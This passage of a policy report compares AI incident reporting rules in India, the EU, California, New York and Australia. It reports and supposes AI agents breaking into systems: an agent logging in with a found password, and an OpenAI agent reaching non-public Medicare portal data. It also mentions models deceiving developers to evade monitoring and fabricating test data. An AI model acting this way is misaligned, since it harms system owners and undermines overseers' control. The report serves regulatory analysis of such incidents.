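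| Indian model developer | The same, plus a record of which customers use which version of its model | The same questions, probably with fewer people to answer them |
| Large company that uses AI agents | A list of its agents, with each one's permissions and the employee in charge, action logs, contract terms on notice and logs, and someone on duty at night | Details that it has to get from suppliers, and follow-up reports to keep consistent with those for other regulators |
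| Small firm | One page with contact details for CERT-In and its suppliers, the name of the person who decides and that of a deputy | Little work if CERT-In only adds a question about AI, but a serious problem if it shortens the deadline |

The foreign provider usually knows most about what happened, but would be the hardest for India to punish. Its Indian customers may have more influence over it than CERT-In does. FinBox, which sells technology to lenders, describes suppliers as the "de facto subject" of the Reserve Bank's rules for banks, because banks pass the requirements on to them through contracts. Such contracts work for the provider's customers, but don't help a victim that has no contract with it, like the lender in the main example.

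An Indian developer has the same technical problems as a foreign one but a much greater legal risk, because its managers and offices are in India. If the ministry adds demanding new reporting requirements without finding a way to enforce them abroad, Indian developers could carry most of the burden, even though foreign companies train the most capable models. That would conflict with the government's aim of encouraging home-grown AI. Good records are probably the developer's best protection, because they would show that it had noticed and reported a problem in time.

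A large company may struggle to find out which AI agents it has. A marketing team can connect an agent to the customer database in an afternoon without telling the security team. If the agent does something strange at 2 a.m., the person on duty has to find out who set it up, what it was supposed to do and how to stop it. A list of agents is the cheapest preparation in the table and probably the most valuable. The company also needs one person to check that CERT-In, the sector regulator and later the Data Protection Board all receive the same facts.

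From May 2027, the data protection rules will require companies to keep logs for a year so that they can detect and investigate unauthorised access to personal data. This will help companies that discover an intrusion after CERT-In's 180 days have passed, but it won't help much if the agent entered a system with no personal data in it.

A small firm cannot negotiate special terms with a large model provider, and it may have nobody who reads email at the weekend. It can still prepare a two-line draft report with blanks for the time and the system, and make sure security messages reach someone who can act on them. It should also check how long its suppliers keep logs, because a firm that runs everything on rented software may have few of its own.

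### What industry thinks of the burden

Recent comments on six-hour reporting come mainly from finance, where regulators have been most active. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, thinks the Reserve Bank's deadline for banks is so tight that they will probably have to replace manual reporting with automated systems. This would be expensive, and banks can afford it more easily than small lenders.

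Automation would not have helped the lender in Pune, however. The password was valid, so it raised no alarm, and the first sign of trouble was an email that a person had to read and understand. Software can fill in a form quickly, but someone still has to decide whether an odd event involving an agent is an incident.

The work also involves people outside the security team. According to KPMG (2026), the July directions require boards, senior management, and risk and compliance staff to actively oversee technology risk. This should make it easier to get money for preparation, but it could delay the first report if a company lets each of these people approve the wording. The simplest remedy is to authorise one person in advance to send the first report without asking anyone.

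The complaint about duplication seems justified. Middle-tier lenders and above have to notify both CERT-In and the Reserve Bank, whose directions apply in addition to other laws, so one report does not replace the other. The Reserve Bank has known about the overlap since at least 2017, when non-bank lenders had 24 hours to report. In its *Template for reporting Cyber Incidents* that year, it asked lenders for the separate times at which they had told the Reserve Bank, CERT-In and other agencies.

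SEBI has made a small start on a common format. Its circular *Alignment of SEBI's Cyber Incident Reporting Portal with FIRE Format* (SEBI, 2026) adopted a standard form that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, designed so that regulators could ask for the same information in the same way. The Reserve Bank takes many of its definitions, including that of a cyber incident, from the same body. If the Reserve Bank and CERT-In also accepted the FIRE format, the lender's group could write one report on the password incident and send it to everyone. CERT-In could do this without a change in the law, because it already accepts reports in any readable format. A single portal that forwarded each report to the right authorities would save more time, but the authorities would have to agree on who may see what.

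CERT-In gives all firms the same six-hour deadline, while the Reserve Bank exempts the smallest lenders from its reporting duty and asks more of larger ones. There is a good argument for making small firms report, because they can hold very sensitive data and attackers can use their systems to reach larger companies. But this does not show that they need to report as quickly as large firms. CERT-In could give small firms 24 hours to report incidents that are over, and keep the six-hour deadline for those still in progress.

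Regulators reply that a fast report protects other companies. In its August circular, quoted by Outlook Money, SEBI calls prompt reporting "crucial to contain the attack, implement mitigation measures and strengthen defences". SEBI left its deadlines unchanged.

The argument is strong when an attack is spreading. If the agent had found the lender's password in a file that a software supplier had published by mistake, the supplier's other customers might be exposed too, and a warning that afternoon could protect them. The argument is weaker for an intrusion that ended three weeks ago and affected one company. In both cases, the benefit depends on someone passing the warning on. The lender must send its reports within six hours, but it can choose whether to warn other lenders through IB-CART, a centre that analyses threats to Indian banks. The Reserve Bank's directions say only that lenders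 "may" share what they learn with the centre. CERT-In and the Reserve Bank have no published deadline for warning other lenders.

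## How other jurisdictions require AI incidents to be reported

The European Union, California and New York have written reporting duties specifically for AI, while India relies on one written for computer security. Those AI duties mostly apply to companies that develop or supply AI, which have days to report serious harm. Under India's rule, almost any organisation must report a break-in within six hours, even if nobody was harmed.

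Some of the foreign duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | Who reports | What counts | First report due | Maximum penalty | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: 2022 Directions | Almost any organisation | 20 types of security incident | Six hours | A year in prison, 10 million rupees, or both | Yes |
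| EU: high-risk systems | The system's provider | Four kinds of serious harm | Two, 10 or 15 days | Each member state decides | Not in practice |
| EU: most capable general models | The model's provider | The same harms. A voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", or two to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
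| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much the same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the product safety regulator) of the country where they happened. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

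Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of when it or, "where applicable", the company using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. As in India, the first report may be incomplete.

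A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms, a definition that the European Commission repeats in its draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). The harms are death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The definition does not require a security breach, so a credit model that unlawfully discriminates against some applicants could count, although CERT-In's duty does not cover it. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded from the draft's examples that the Commission intends a broad scope.

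Two parts of Article 73 would be useful in India. First, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This matters for AI because retraining a model straight after an incident may make the original behaviour impossible to reproduce. Second, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, whereas CERT-In has only a service standard for acknowledging reports.

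According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidance also transfers a provider's obligations to the company using its high-risk system if that company cannot reach the provider, for instance because it has had no reply within 24 hours. A French employer could then have to investigate recruitment software built by a small American developer.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has little practical effect so far, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as in force by late July, delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2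 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, so lawyers could argue about whether its own start date moved.

In the meantime, companies in the EU still have to report many security incidents. The nearest European equivalent of India's duty is a cybersecurity directive called NIS2, which mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. India sets a stricter first deadline but has no general equivalent of the later two. Latham & Watkins notes that, under the draft guidance, organisations with equivalent duties such as those in NIS2 would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights.

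### The most capable general models

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

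The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies the numbers for companies that sign it:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
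- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports cover the model involved, the chain of events and the root cause. A company that refuses to sign must still report incidents by law, but has to show that it complies in some other way.

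This is the closest existing precedent for what India's ministry might mean by tightening the "timeframe and content" of reports. It requires a quick notice followed by fixed later stages, and it covers the AI model as well as the damaged computer. But it applies only to "serious" incidents, which is a weakness in cases like the October intrusions in India. A provider that finds its agent has read a few business records can decide that the breach was minor, and the AI Office may never learn of it.

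### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which the law identifies by the enormous amount of computing they use to train a model. They report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition, most of which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises, has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
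- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is very high. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. It must also have one of the listed causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Only the fourth part of the definition can apply before anyone is harmed.

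The law requires little in the report itself. According to CounselStack, a legal database, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The last item is relevant because models can cause trouble before their release. India's newer form does not include the date.

In California, every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones, with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, face penalties, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Under the bill text published by the California Legislature, large developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from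 using their own models internally. The state could learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident happens.

The public can also report incidents but cannot read the reports. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, found that people cannot obtain them through public-records requests, and that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. California plans to publish more about incidents overall than India does. The first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

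New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, and adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers.

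In New York, reports go to a new state office and contain the same four items as in California. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours rather than 15 days. A company in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline, since the report is short and the company would gain little by sending it to California 12 days later. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, so a victim could not sue under it.

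### What each design catches

The table below shows how the duties would apply to five hypothetical events if the company and the computers were within the jurisdiction. The EU column includes duties that start later.

| Event | India | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent logs in to a supplier's server with a password it found | Yes | Only if the breach is serious, under the code | No |
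| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Yes, as a data breach | Yes, under the code | No |
| A credit model unlawfully refuses a group of applicants | No | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | No |
| An AI safety component in a lift malfunctions and a passenger dies | No, unless someone tampered with it | Yes, from August 2028 | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary work | Only if it also gains unauthorised access | Only if serious harm follows | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

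India's reporting duty covers misbehaving AI agents well, because unauthorised access alone triggers it. California's law is about frontier AI, but a model could break into hundreds of companies without triggering the duty to report if nobody was injured and the damage stayed below a billion dollars.

The European duties are better at catching harm that leaves computer security intact, such as discrimination by a credit model.

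These differences also explain much of the gap between India's six hours and Europe's 15 days, since a break-in is usually more urgent than a biased model and quicker to recognise. The deadlines alone are therefore not evidence that India is stricter than Europe. There is also little agreement on the right deadline, since California chose 15 days and New York chose 72 hours for nearly the same events.

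India also requires both the victim and the business running an agent to report, so one may report what the other has missed or would prefer to hide. California relies mainly on the developer, though members of the public may also submit reports. But when the victim notices nothing, as in the Indian cases of October, only a duty on the developer is likely to help. The foreign laws share a weakness with India's, because they count the time for reporting from discovery or awareness.

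### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

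OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. In its email, OpenAI said the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password and had read parts of internal program files. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or other personal information. The same agent activity also reached three other government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

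No law seems to have required OpenAI to send that email. Australia already had reporting duties for breaches of personal data and attacks on critical infrastructure, but these apply to the organisation that holds the data or runs the infrastructure. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, had noticed nothing. On 6 October OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary committee that they would support a legal duty to report. At the time, each company could decide for itself whether to notify the authorities, according to a report on the hearing by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that with a clear law, companies would no longer have to make that decision alone.

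The breach went unreported for 83 days, which angered the public. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the delay by at most 29 days because, as far as the documents show, OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach during the first 54. The table shows how different deadlines would have affected the remaining 29 days, assuming that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Deadline | Report due by | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
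|---|---|---|
| Six hours, as in India | 12 August | 29 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 15 August | 26 |
| Five days, as in the EU code for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 14 |

The difference between a six-hour and a five-day deadline is small here compared with having no deadline at all, and the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. California's and New York's laws would not have required a report of this breach, since nobody was hurt and nothing catastrophic happened. The EU code would have required one only if OpenAI had judged the breach serious. On a literal reading, India's 2022 Directions would have covered the breach if the server had been in India.

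An earlier warning would still have helped, even though the agent had finished its work in June. Services Australia confirmed the flaw only on 15 September, and until someone repaired it, a criminal could have exploited the same flaw. A report in mid-August could have led to a repair about a month sooner.

The government also lost time after it received the email. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A law requiring reports to go to one named recipient, with staff on duty to read them, might have saved a week. India has a single agency to write to, with a help desk open 24 hours a day.

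### Australia's planned rules

Australia was considering a reporting duty before the breach became public. On 18 September, cmwlsn (2026), in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, linked to a news story about proposed national AI standards that included such a duty. On 24 September the government ordered a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), include reporting thresholds and AI companies' duty to notify. By 25 September, laws with mandatory reporting were possible in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

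On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering both misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents. This is less definite than headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), but the government did go further than the recommendation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a new regulator with power to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet said how many hours or days "rapidly" would mean.

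ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes misaligned behaviour as conduct that conflicts with the developers' intentions. A duty to report all such conduct would cover models that fabricate data in a test, which India's duty does not. It could also produce many trivial reports, so the Australian government would need a threshold for reporting and staff who can tell a warning sign from an ordinary mistake. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those staff were in the plan. The same question applies to CERT-In, which is short of staff.

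The review also suggested considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for making the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", Bot Mutiny reports. His argument is persuasive when fines are as small as California's. But India's threat of prison has led to no known prosecution, and such threats may discourage companies from searching their own logs.

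The fourth recommendation asks the government to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protections for AI developers that disclose them. The model would be Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the authorities can use information that companies share about cyber incidents. A similar rule in India could stop a voluntary report to the planned AI incident database from being used as evidence that the company missed CERT-In's six-hour deadline.
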